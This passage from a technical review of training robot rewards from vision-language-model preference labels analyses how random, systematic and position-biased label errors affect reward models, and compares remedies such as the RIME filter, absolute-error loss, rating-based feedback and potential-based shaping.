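Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, trace many such mistakes to the instruction. A VLM given the goal tends to treat the robot as achieving it. In April 2026 they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote code that rewarded any change between frames, so the robot received rewards for moving.

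Their remedy is to ask the VLM to describe the video without giving it the instruction. A separate call then works out what success would look like and scores the description against it. They tested the method with 28 models from four families, and it worked better with more capable ones. With GPT-6 Astra, it did better than all seven competing reward models on three benchmarks, including the one from *RoboReward*.

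These are scores for whole attempts, so they can't be converted into an error rate for comparisons. The assumption of success may do less harm in a comparison because it applies equally to both images. But the labellers in RL-VLM-F and in the audits by Müller and Kudenko and by Li and colleagues were all given the goal when they described the images, so the same bias could have affected their descriptions.

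## Mathematical analysis of label error

An audit measures how often labels are wrong, but labels with the same error rate can lead to very different rewards, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. Simple models of each kind of error show how many extra labels it takes to offset random errors and what a reward model learns from systematic ones.

### What random flips do to a reward

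Let P be the probability that a labeller would prefer the first segment if it made no mistakes, and suppose that each answer then flips with probability e, whatever the segments show. A label can favour the first segment because the answer did and stayed as it was, or because the answer favoured the second segment and flipped. The probability of such a label is

$$\tilde P = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P.$$

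Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan analyse language-model training under this kind of error in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Christiano and colleagues' adjustment for careless contractors, 0.9P + 0.05, is the same formula with e = 0.05.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

When e is below ½, the two probabilities lie on the same side of ½, so most labels still favour the better segment. At e = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ most favour the worse segment.

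Flipped labels shrink the gaps between fitted rewards, and large gaps shrink much more than small ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1 − P)). On a clear-cut pair, P is close to 1, but if a fraction e of labels is flipped, only about a fraction 1 − e of them favour the better option. The fitted gap therefore cannot exceed ln((1 − e)/e). With 20% of labels flipped, this limit is 1.39. A true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99, and a true gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36.

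In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward that ranks options correctly is enough to improve on the starting policy. Their proof covers single choices, such as a language model's reply to a prompt. An agent that takes many steps adds up its rewards, so the sizes of the rewards matter too. Suppose one route earns rewards of 5 and 0, for a total of 5, and another earns 2 and 2, for a total of 4. If the labeller compares each situation with one whose reward is 0 and flips 20% of its answers, the fitted rewards total 1.36 for the first route and 1.97 for the second, so the agent takes the worse route.

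Even the order can fail when the comparisons link images only through a chain. Take four images of a drawer: closed, a third open, two-thirds open and fully open. Suppose that all pairs are clear-cut, that 20% of labels flip, and that the labeller sees only three of the six possible pairs:

- fully open and closed
- two-thirds open and a third open
- a third open and closed

Each comparison adds a gap of about 1.39, so the fully open drawer scores 1.39 above the closed one, and the drawer that is two-thirds open scores 2.77 above it. The reward model ranks the two open drawers in the wrong order, although most labels on every pair were right. If the labeller compares all six pairs equally often, the fit ranks images by how often they win, which gives the correct order. Random sampling of pairs, as in RL-VLM-F, comes close to this. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) lists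 the connectivity of the comparisons and the size of the reward gaps as the factors that determine how many labels are needed to learn a reward.

### How many more labels random errors require

When two segments are close in quality, P is near ½ and the labeller's votes are split almost evenly. With n labels, the expected lead of the better segment grows in proportion to n, and the random variation in the count grows with √n. Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2e and leave the variation almost unchanged. To restore the original certainty, the number of labels must therefore grow by a factor of

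$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

The table gives this factor for three flip rates. The last column gives the number of labels needed for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time on clear-cut pairs, for which one error-free label would be enough.

| Flip rate | Largest fitted gap | Factor for close pairs | Labels for a clear-cut pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 4 | 9 |
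| 40% | 0.41 | 25 | about 65 |

The number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the error rate increases. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 25% cuts the number of labels by more than five-sixths, while reducing it from 10% to zero cuts it by only about a third.

The calculation assumes independent labels. A VLM often gives the same answer when asked the same question again, so the extra labels have to come from other pairs that show a similar situation. The reward model in effect averages these labels, because it gives similar images similar scores.

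Labels can also be weak because the labeller hardly notices the difference between the segments. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models human labellers by multiplying the true reward gap δ by an attention factor β, which is small when the relevant detail is hard to see. To decide which of two options is better with an error probability of at most α, any method needs at least

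$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels. For α = 5% and βδ = 0.1, that is 324. Halving the attention quadruples the number, and with no attention at all no number is enough. An even split of votes can therefore mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the labeller overlooked. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

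In the soccer task, the goal can hide the ball. Suppose a labeller favours both progress and a visible ball. Let p be the ball's progress towards the goal, from 0 to 1, and let v be 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it isn't. The true reward is 4p, but the labeller answers as if the reward were 4p + 6v.

| Position of the ball | p | v | True reward | Reward implied by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
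| Far from the goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Just in front of the goal | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| In the goal | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The labeller picks the better of the two visible positions 88% of the time. It picks the ball in the goal over the ball in front of the goal only 2% of the time, and over the distant ball only 12% of the time. If one pair in 20 includes a ball in the goal, split evenly between these two cases, and the rest compare the two visible positions, the label error rate is 16%.

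The reward model might rank the positions correctly by luck with few labels, but with more it converges on 4p + 6v, and an agent trained on it learns to stop the ball just short of the goal. A labeller with 40% random error would do better in the long run, because most of its labels on each of the three pairs would be right.

The training loss does not reveal this error. Xing shows that a bias that adds a fixed bonus to each option fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the loss is as low as for an unbiased labeller with the same spread of answers. Xing also proves more generally that, for any set of answer probabilities and any reward, some pattern of bias makes the two consistent. The labels alone therefore cannot show whether a reward is right, so it has to be checked against another source, such as the task's actual outcome.

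A reward model can learn the wrong ranking even if the labeller is usually right on every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of three options A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The labeller detects the difference between B and C easily but the other differences only faintly. In one setting, it prefers A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

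Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 human votes comparing pairs of language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model can reproduce it, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small. The votes also came from many people and prompts, which can produce cycles even if every voter pays attention.

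Some errors that depend on content are less harmful. Li and colleagues use a function N for the probability that an answer is reversed. For a given kind of pair, most labels are right if N is below ½ and wrong if it is above ½. When a labeller guesses between near-identical images, N is close to ½, so those labels add almost no information but don't favour the wrong image. If N is low for distant pairs, the reward model can still learn the overall trend and interpolate. This probably explains how the agent in the pole-balancing experiment learned with 46% of labels wrong.

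One of the formulas Li and colleagues propose for simulating such errors sets N to 1 divided by the squared distance between the segments, up to a maximum of 1. The closest pairs therefore always get the wrong label, whereas guessing would label about half of them correctly. Experiments with this formula may overstate the harm done by a labeller that merely can't tell similar segments apart.

### Position bias after shuffling

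On the window task, the VLM tested by Müller and Kudenko chose the second image 93.6% of the time. When the order is random, the second image is the better one in only half of the pairs. At least 43.6% of the answers must therefore be wrong, and accuracy cannot exceed 56.4%, however well the model understands windows. For a labeller that chooses the second image a share q of the time, the general limit is

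$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \left|q - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The measured accuracy was 54.7%, so position bias accounts for almost all of the errors. On the button task, the limit was 69% and the accuracy was 59.4%, so other mistakes account for about ten percentage points.

Nishimori and colleagues analyse a labeller with this kind of bias, which makes mistakes at one rate when the first option is better and at another when the second is. They prove that if the order is random, the expected loss is the same as with random flips at the average of the two rates, because the reward model scores each option separately and so cannot represent position. On the window task, the error rates are roughly 89% when the first image was better and 2% when the second was, for an average of about 45%.

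At that average, the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² is about 113. The actual increase in the number of labels needed is harder to state, because the proof assumes that the two rates are the same for every pair. The reward model can learn from few labels on the minority of window pairs where the VLM's choice didn't depend on the order. On the other pairs, the opposite labels cancel out no matter how many the model receives.

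### Memorised labels

The argument so far is about averages over many labels for the same kind of pair. In a real training run, each pair may have only one label. A network with enough parameters can then reach near-zero loss by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones, in which case the averaging no longer happens.

Reward models usually memorise wrong labels late in training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they fit the noise in their data. Learning a pattern such as "a more open drawer is better" reduces the loss on thousands of pairs at once, while memorising a wrong label reduces it on only one.

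Between these two stages, wrong labels stand out. Suppose the loss on every correct label has fallen to ρ or less. The reward model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ) (here e is the base of natural logarithms), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite answer. If a label contradicts the pattern, its loss is therefore at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

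For ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35, more than 20 times the loss on any correct label. Cheng and colleagues use this gap to filter out suspect labels. The gap disappears once the network has memorised the wrong labels, and it does not appear at all for systematic errors that the network has learned as part of the pattern, like those of the soccer labeller.

Stopping early is another way to avoid memorisation. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse language models that train for a limited number of steps, until the loss has fallen only by some constant factor. If the data form two tight, well-separated clusters, the model orders nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate stays below ½ by a margin proportional to

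$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}},$$

where N is the number of comparisons. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 makes this margin about seven times smaller. At a flip rate of exactly ½, the expected error on new pairs is also ½. Images from a robot task are unlikely to form two neat clusters, since a drawer opens gradually, so the result is at best a rough guide for reward models like those in RL-VLM-F. Those models also keep training on old labels each time new ones arrive, which gives them many chances to memorise.

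### Cross-entropy and absolute error

The choice of loss affects how strongly a wrong label pulls on the reward model. Let p now be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and the absolute error is 1 − p. Their slopes with respect to the reward gap have the sizes

$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1-p, \qquad \text{absolute error: } p(1-p).$$

| Probability given to the label | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of absolute error |
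|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the reward model is 95% confident and the label contradicts it, the gradient of cross-entropy is 20 times as large as that of absolute error. The smaller gradient helps if the label is wrong, because it does little to make the network memorise the label, but it also slows correction if the reward model is wrong.

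Absolute error also has a useful property in the limit. For any pair, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1. If L is the loss for the correct label, the expected loss with flips is therefore

$$(1-e)L + e(1-L) = (1-2e)L + e.$$

With absolute error, flipped labels shrink the loss and shift it by a constant, but the same reward still minimises it. Cross-entropy lacks this property because a large reward gap raises the loss on a flipped label far more than it lowers the loss on a correct one, which is why the fitted gaps have a limit. However, as Nishimori and colleagues note, absolute error recovers only the order of the rewards, not their size.

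The experiment tested both losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. A small network trained for 100 passes through the data. The figures are the percentages of new pairs the network ordered correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
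| Absolute error | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |

Memorisation over 100 passes probably caused the difference. A shortage of information cannot explain it, since both networks had the same number of labels. The "unhinged" loss also has the constant-sum property but reached only 77.7% with no flipped labels, so the property doesn't guarantee a good reward model.

Müller and Kudenko compared cross-entropy and absolute error with real VLM labels on four Meta-World tasks and found little difference. They suspect the reason is position bias, which keeps the predicted probabilities near ½, where the slopes of the two losses differ only by a factor of about two. The design of the reward model can also limit this difference in slope. In RL-VLM-F, the tanh output keeps every predicted probability above 0.12, so the slope of cross-entropy is never more than about eight times that of absolute error.

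### Embeddings on the same scale

An embedding-based reward has no label error rate, but its errors can also be measured on pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* defines the accuracy of any reward as the share of test pairs it orders the same way as the true reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the same test to longer stretches of behaviour by checking whether the difference in return has the same sign as a person's preference. The share of pairs ordered incorrectly, the pair-ordering error, can be computed for a cosine similarity, a learned reward model or a hand-written formula.

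In the Reward-Zero check, the similarity score rose on 13 of 18 steps towards the goal, an error rate of 28%. This rate is fixed because the encoder doesn't change and there are no labels to add. If a labeller's errors are random, the reward model's error falls as labels accumulate. Even if the labeller is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent labels on a clear-cut pair is wrong only 27% of the time. If the labeller's errors are systematic, the reward model's error levels off at a rate that may be higher or lower than the embedding's.

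Like a label error rate, the measure depends on the choice of test pairs. It also counts every pair equally. In the soccer example, the reward 4p + 6v puts only 5% of the pairs in the wrong order, yet the agent never scores. A reward with an error of 28% could be more useful if it misordered only pairs of images that look almost the same.

### Published bounds

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a reward fitted to n comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the weights and features are bounded, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is then at most

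$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number γ falls almost exponentially as the possible range of rewards grows. If the largest possible reward rises from 2 to 5, the bound requires about 250 times as many comparisons, because answers on very clear-cut pairs reveal little about the size of the gap.

The error measures accuracy only in directions that the comparisons cover, so a small error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it uses. The loss disappears with more data if the method lowers its estimates for options that the labeller has rarely compared. In RL-VLM-F, the agent's behaviour supplies new pairs, which should improve coverage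 of the places it visits most.

For noisy comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given result therefore grows by 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for close pairs. The proof requires random flips at a known rate below ½, a simple class of policies and a starting policy that covers the relevant options. It also requires a corrected loss,

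$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e},$$

which on average equals the loss on error-free labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derived the bound for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the corrected loss works for reward models too. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. A designer who uses a VLM would have to estimate e, and no single value of e describes a labeller that is reliable on some pairs and wrong on others.

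More labels also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much any policy can gain from M comparisons. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If every response is available as an answer to every prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}.$$

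Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%. The same limit holds for error-free labels and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In experiments with language models, the square root of the logarithm fitted the results well in both cases.

This may help explain why agents often tolerate poor labels. If random errors in 40% of labels made 20,000 comparisons worth only 800, the formula's limit on the gain would fall by about 17%. This estimate is rough, because neighbouring images of a robot task are far from independent, and it applies only to random errors.

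## Experiments with corrupted labels and the remedies tested

The formulas for random errors predict how many labels a given error rate wastes, but they don't describe an agent that is still learning. To measure the effect on the agent, researchers add errors deliberately. A program labels every pair correctly using the environment's true reward, then reverses a chosen share of the labels, such as 20%. The reward model and the agent train on these labels. If nothing else changes, any difference between agents trained with 10% and 30% wrong labels comes from the errors or from chance.

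Experiments with real labellers can't isolate the cause in this way, because two VLMs with different error rates also differ in which pairs they get wrong and how often they decline to choose.

However, randomly reversed labels are a poor imitation of a VLM's answers. A VLM can decline to answer or favour the second image, and random reversal reproduces neither behaviour. It also mislabels easy pairs as often as hard ones. In a drawer-opening task, a VLM that is wrong on 20% of pairs may almost never prefer a closed drawer to a fully open one, but random reversal at the same rate produces that label for one such pair in five.

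### RIME's filter and warm start

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME in 2024 to cope with random errors. It adds a filter for suspect labels to PEBBLE and changes how the reward model starts. The filter relies on the gap in loss between correct and wrong labels that exists before a network memorises its data. After each new batch of labels, the program calculates the loss of every stored label and sorts the labels as follows:

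1. It keeps a label if the loss is below a lower threshold.
2. It reverses a label if the loss is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. The reward model gives such a label a probability of less than 0.001.
3. It leaves out the remaining labels until the next update, when they get another chance.

The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s.$$

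Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The first two terms approximate the smallest loss a wrong label can have if no correct label has a loss above ρ. The last term adds tolerance, because a correct label can have a high loss when the agent has just started doing something new. The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

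If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 3.85 early in training and 2.85 later. A label with a predicted probability of 4% has a loss of 3.22, so the program keeps it early on and drops it later. A label with a predicted probability of 0.05% has a loss of 7.6, so the program reverses it.

These thresholds suit the 50-step segments in RIME, where the reward model can predict a preference with probability close to 1. In RL-VLM-F, the tanh output limits the loss on a pair of single images to about 2.1, so no label could reach the upper threshold. Ghosh and colleagues later reused the filter in their method.

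A filter based on the reward model's predictions is of little use before the reward model has learned anything. PEBBLE makes this problem worse. It first trains the agent on a reward for novelty, then keeps the policy but resets the critic. The new critic learns from a reward model fitted to a few labels, some of them wrong, and the policy loses much of what it had learned.

RIME instead trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during the first phase, so the policy, critic and reward model are consistent when the first labels arrive. With 30% of labels wrong, this warm start reduced the drop in performance on two walking tasks and sped up the recovery.

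### Results with up to 30% random errors

Cheng and colleagues tested five error rates from 10% to 30% on six tasks, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives averages over the five rates.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | Return | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah running | Return | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged robot walking | Return | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button | Success | 50% | 86% |
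| Sweeping an object into a hole | Success | 19% | 52% |
| Hammering | Success | 26% | 42% |

RIME did much better on every task except the cheetah. Three other extensions of PEBBLE, all meant to get more out of each label, did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks. One of them, SURF, creates extra labels from the reward model's own predictions, and Li and colleagues suggest this may multiply the model's mistakes.

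RIME's lead is only partly due to better handling of errors. With no wrong labels for its filter to remove, it still reached a success rate of 56% at hammering, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. The warm start is the more likely cause of that gap, although there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the parts separately with 30% of labels wrong:

| Version | Walker, return | Button, success |
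|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| PEBBLE with warm start | 483 | 26% |
| PEBBLE with filter | 457 | 65% |
| RIME (both) | 741 | 80% |

The filter worked without the warm start on the button task, which had 20,000 labels. On the walker task, which had only 1,000, neither the filter nor the warm start achieved much alone. With so few labels, the reward model is probably too inaccurate at first to identify the wrong ones.

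A simpler filter, which drops a gradually increasing share of the labels with the highest loss, up to 30%, came close to RIME on some tasks. With this filter, PEBBLE pressed the button in 74% of attempts, and the four-legged robot's return was 295, compared with 301 for RIME. The gap was larger at hammering (38% against 59% for RIME) and on the walker. The 30% limit happened to equal the true error rate, which a designer would not know for a new task. Label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95, made almost no difference.

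The researchers then replaced the program with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students gave 100 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward written by experts. RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the contradictions may reflect different ideas of a good backflip, so the students' real error rate could be lower.

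### Trading labels for accuracy

In the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels on most tasks when the error rate reached 20%, so those results understate the effect of the errors. They also ran RIME with different numbers of labels at the same error rate. Those runs can be used to check the formula from the mathematical analysis, which says that n labels with a random error rate e are worth about n(1 − 2e)² error-free labels.

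The table sorts the results by this value. N is 500 labels for the walker, 2,000 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the button.

| Labels | Error rate | Worth in error-free labels | Walker | Four-legged robot | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 30% | 0.16 N | 493 | 117 | 39% |
| 2N | 30% | 0.32 N | 741 | 301 | 80% |
| N | 20% | 0.36 N | 806 | 400 | 92% |
| N | 10% | 0.64 N | 909 | 484 | 100% |
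| 2N | 20% | 0.72 N | 894 | 477 | 93% |

On all three tasks, performance rises with the calculated value and then levels off. The match is closer than one might expect, since the formula ignores the filter and the agent's changing behaviour. This pattern also explains why raising the error rate from 20% to 30% did so much more damage than raising it from 10% to 20%. The agent still has nearly enough information for these tasks at a 20% error rate, but not at 30%.

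Doubling the number of labels at a 30% error rate recovered most of the lost performance. If the errors are random, a designer with a cheap labeller may therefore do better to buy more labels than to look for a better filter.

### Errors that depend on the segments

In January 2026, Li and colleagues used RIME's test setup to compare random errors with errors that depend on the pair. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, choosing the pairs in several ways:

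- **Similar segments:** pairs whose segments are close together, measured either directly or after compression by a neural network
- **Feature size:** pairs whose segments differ in the size of a particular feature, such as the torque in the robot's joints
- **Uncertain pairs:** pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores
- **Mixtures:** pairs chosen by a combination of uncertainty and one of the other criteria
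- **Adversarial:** pairs on which the wrong label agrees best with the reward model's current prediction

The next table gives RIME's average return with 30% of labels wrong. Every row has the same error rate.

| Errors | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 |
| Similar segments (direct distance) | 517 | 381 | 214 | 1,306 |
| Feature size | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,477 |
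| Uncertain pairs | 498 | 182 | 195 | 865 |
| Similar and uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 | 1,124 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 | 714 |

The error rate alone is a poor predictor of how well the agent will do. On the button task, the return with 30% wrong labels ranged from 714 to 3,477 depending on which labels were wrong. Errors that depend on the pair were usually worse than random ones. On the three walking and running tasks, they led to a lower return in 65 of 96 settings. With 30% wrong labels, however, most of these errors harmed the walker less than random ones did.

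RIME's performance on the walker task may also not replicate well. With 1,000 labels and 30% random errors, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME, about twice what Li and colleagues obtained with the same settings. PEBBLE reached 535 in the newer runs, beating RIME even though RIME was built to handle this kind of error. Both averages come from only five runs with widely varying results.

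### Do plain methods beat the filter?

Li and colleagues report that methods without a filter outperformed RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and judged that it was not consistently the best in 94% of cases for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the four-legged robot. But four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the cheetah result counts clearly against RIME.

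The filter looks better in a direct comparison with PEBBLE, which doesn't have one. In the study's tables, PEBBLE's final return was higher than RIME's in only 4 of 24 settings with random errors and 39 of 132 with errors that depend on the pair. Nearly half of those 39 were on the cheetah task. The filter therefore loses some of its advantage when errors are systematic, and it can fail badly. With 40% errors on similar and uncertain pairs, RIME's return on the cheetah task was 0.04, while PEBBLE's was 280.

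There is less evidence from actual VLM labels. Li and colleagues trained agents on labels from three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and then on labels with the same share of random errors. The smallest model's errors did far less harm than random ones on the pole-balancing task, but random errors led to the better return in four of the six comparisons. With the middle-sized model, which was wrong on 7% of the pole pairs, the agent's return was −158, compared with −22 for random errors. They did only one run with each of the larger models, so the results do not establish which kind of error is worse in practice.

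### Why a filter based on loss can miss wrong labels

RIME's filter detects labels that strongly contradict the reward model, so it can miss wrong labels on pairs of segments that the model scores almost equally. For such a pair, both possible labels have a loss of about 0.69. For example, if the model gives the wrong label a probability of 45%, that label has a loss of 0.80 and the correct one a loss of 0.60. Both losses are far below a threshold of 2.85, so the filter keeps the label whether it is right or wrong.

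Errors on uncertain pairs can be harmful. Mixing up two similar images does little harm, but the reward model can also be uncertain about a pair because it hasn't yet learned an important difference. In this experiment, the program also reverses the label on every pair it selects, so the reward model gets consistently wrong labels where it has most to learn.

A systematic error can also make the filter drop or reverse correct labels. In the soccer example from the mathematical analysis, most labels favour a visible ball in front of the goal over a ball inside the goal. Once the reward model has learned this mistake with 98% confidence, the few correct labels have a loss of 3.9 each, high enough for the filter to drop them. If the confidence rose above 99.9%, the filter would reverse them instead. This would make the mistake harder to correct than in plain PEBBLE, which continues to train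 on the correct labels.

Li and colleagues designed the adversarial errors to exploit the filter. On the three Meta-World tasks, these errors led to a lower return than random errors at every error rate. On the walker task, they led to a higher return than random errors at every rate, so an error that gets past the filter is not necessarily harmful.

A designer who knows what kind of pair the labeller gets wrong can remove those pairs without looking at the labels. Li and colleagues tried this on the walker task with errors on pairs of similar segments. When they removed the most similar pairs, as many as there were errors, the agents consistently beat those trained with ordinary RIME. Keeping only the most dissimilar half also helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong, and doesn't require knowing the error rate. Removing similar pairs might work with a VLM, since the audits suggest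 that similar images cause many of its mistakes, but it would not help with the hidden soccer ball.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle conflicting labels by training several reward models, called experts, and a network that sets each expert's weight for a given stretch of behaviour. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, this predicted preferences more reliably than strong methods with a single reward model, and the agents also performed better. The approach suits labellers with different tastes, but if a single VLM makes a systematic mistake, one of the experts could learn that mistake.

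### Ratings instead of comparisons

The remedies described so far keep the comparisons and change how the reward model learns from them. ERL-VLM, the method in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, asks the vision-language model for ratings instead of comparisons.

The reward model still outputs a number, so the method has to connect numbers to categories such as bad, average and good. It rescales the predicted scores in each training batch to run from 0 to 1 and divides this range at boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on up to 1. For a rescaled score x, the predicted probability of category i is proportional to

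$$e^{-(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})}.$$

The exponent is positive if x lies between the category's two boundaries and negative if it lies outside them. The boundaries move so that each category contains as many scores as the number of ratings the VLM gave in that category.

Learning from ratings fails when one category dominates. Early in training, almost every image of the drawer is rated bad. If one image in 500 is rated good, more than a third of random batches of 512 images contain no good ones, and the program cannot learn from those batches where "good" begins. Balanced batches, which always include every category, prevent this. Comparisons rarely have this problem, because either segment can win.

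Luu and colleagues removed each of their changes in turn on the Meta-World tasks and found that the switch from cross-entropy to absolute error mattered most. The balanced batches helped mainly on the sweeping and drawer tasks. Label smoothing was ineffective, as it was in the RIME experiments.

Gemini 1.5 Pro rated images from successful attempts ten times each, and the ratings sometimes changed even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Counting only bad and good ratings, it was right about 90% of the time for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for soccer. Two rating categories worked best for sweeping, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be half open. Using four categories made the results worse on both tasks.

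Even so, ERL-VLM's agents beat RL-VLM-F's on every task except the drawer one. They also beat agents trained on the true reward for success on two types of household task, picking up an object and putting one down. This is plausible because the true reward comes only at the end, while the ratings also reward progress.

The prompts may have contributed to the gap on the household tasks. The rating prompt included instructions to choose "average" when the task was partly complete or the step seemed critical, such as when the target object came into view. With these instructions, the designer told the labeller how to reward progress. Under the comparison prompt, the labeller only had to choose which segment achieved the goal better. Testing both methods with the same hint about progress would show how much of the advantage comes from ratings.

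Rankings are another alternative. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ranks three to five images from Meta-World at a time. The reward model learns from the rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. For three images, it multiplies the probability that the first beats the other two by the probability that the second beats the third:

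$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ 3) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{R_2}}{e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}.$$

A ranking of five images implies ten comparisons, which saves queries. But the comparisons are not independent, because if the VLM misjudges one image, up to four of them can be wrong.

### Mixed results for absolute error

The benefit of absolute error in ERL-VLM doesn't carry over to every method. With 30% random label errors, Cheng and colleagues found that switching PEBBLE to absolute error raised success on the button task from 22% to 71%, but raised the walker's return only from 431 to 453. Luu and colleagues found that the same switch improved RL-VLM-F only slightly, which is close to Müller and Kudenko's null result.

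The last two results come from real VLM labels on pairs of single images. Besides position bias, they may be due to ambiguous pairs, which Luu and colleagues suspect hurt RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels did. Segment length may also matter. The reward model can become far more certain with PEBBLE's 50-step segments than with single images, so there is more for absolute error to correct.

Absolute error is worth trying with ratings or long segments, but it is unlikely to correct for a labeller that chooses the second image nine times out of ten.

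### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Müller and Kudenko's own method, VLM-PBRS, accepts that the learned scores will be wrong and limits the damage they can do. It relies on potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999. The potential Φ(s) estimates how promising a state is. For a step from state s to s′, the agent receives the true reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If a closed drawer has a potential of 0.2 and a half-open one 0.6, the agent gains about 0.4 by opening it halfway and loses about 0.4 if the drawer slides shut, so it can't gain by repeating the movement. In RL-VLM-F, the learned score is the reward, so an agent that holds the drawer half open receives a reward of 0.6 at every step.

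The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted sum of the extra rewards over T steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even if every label was wrong.

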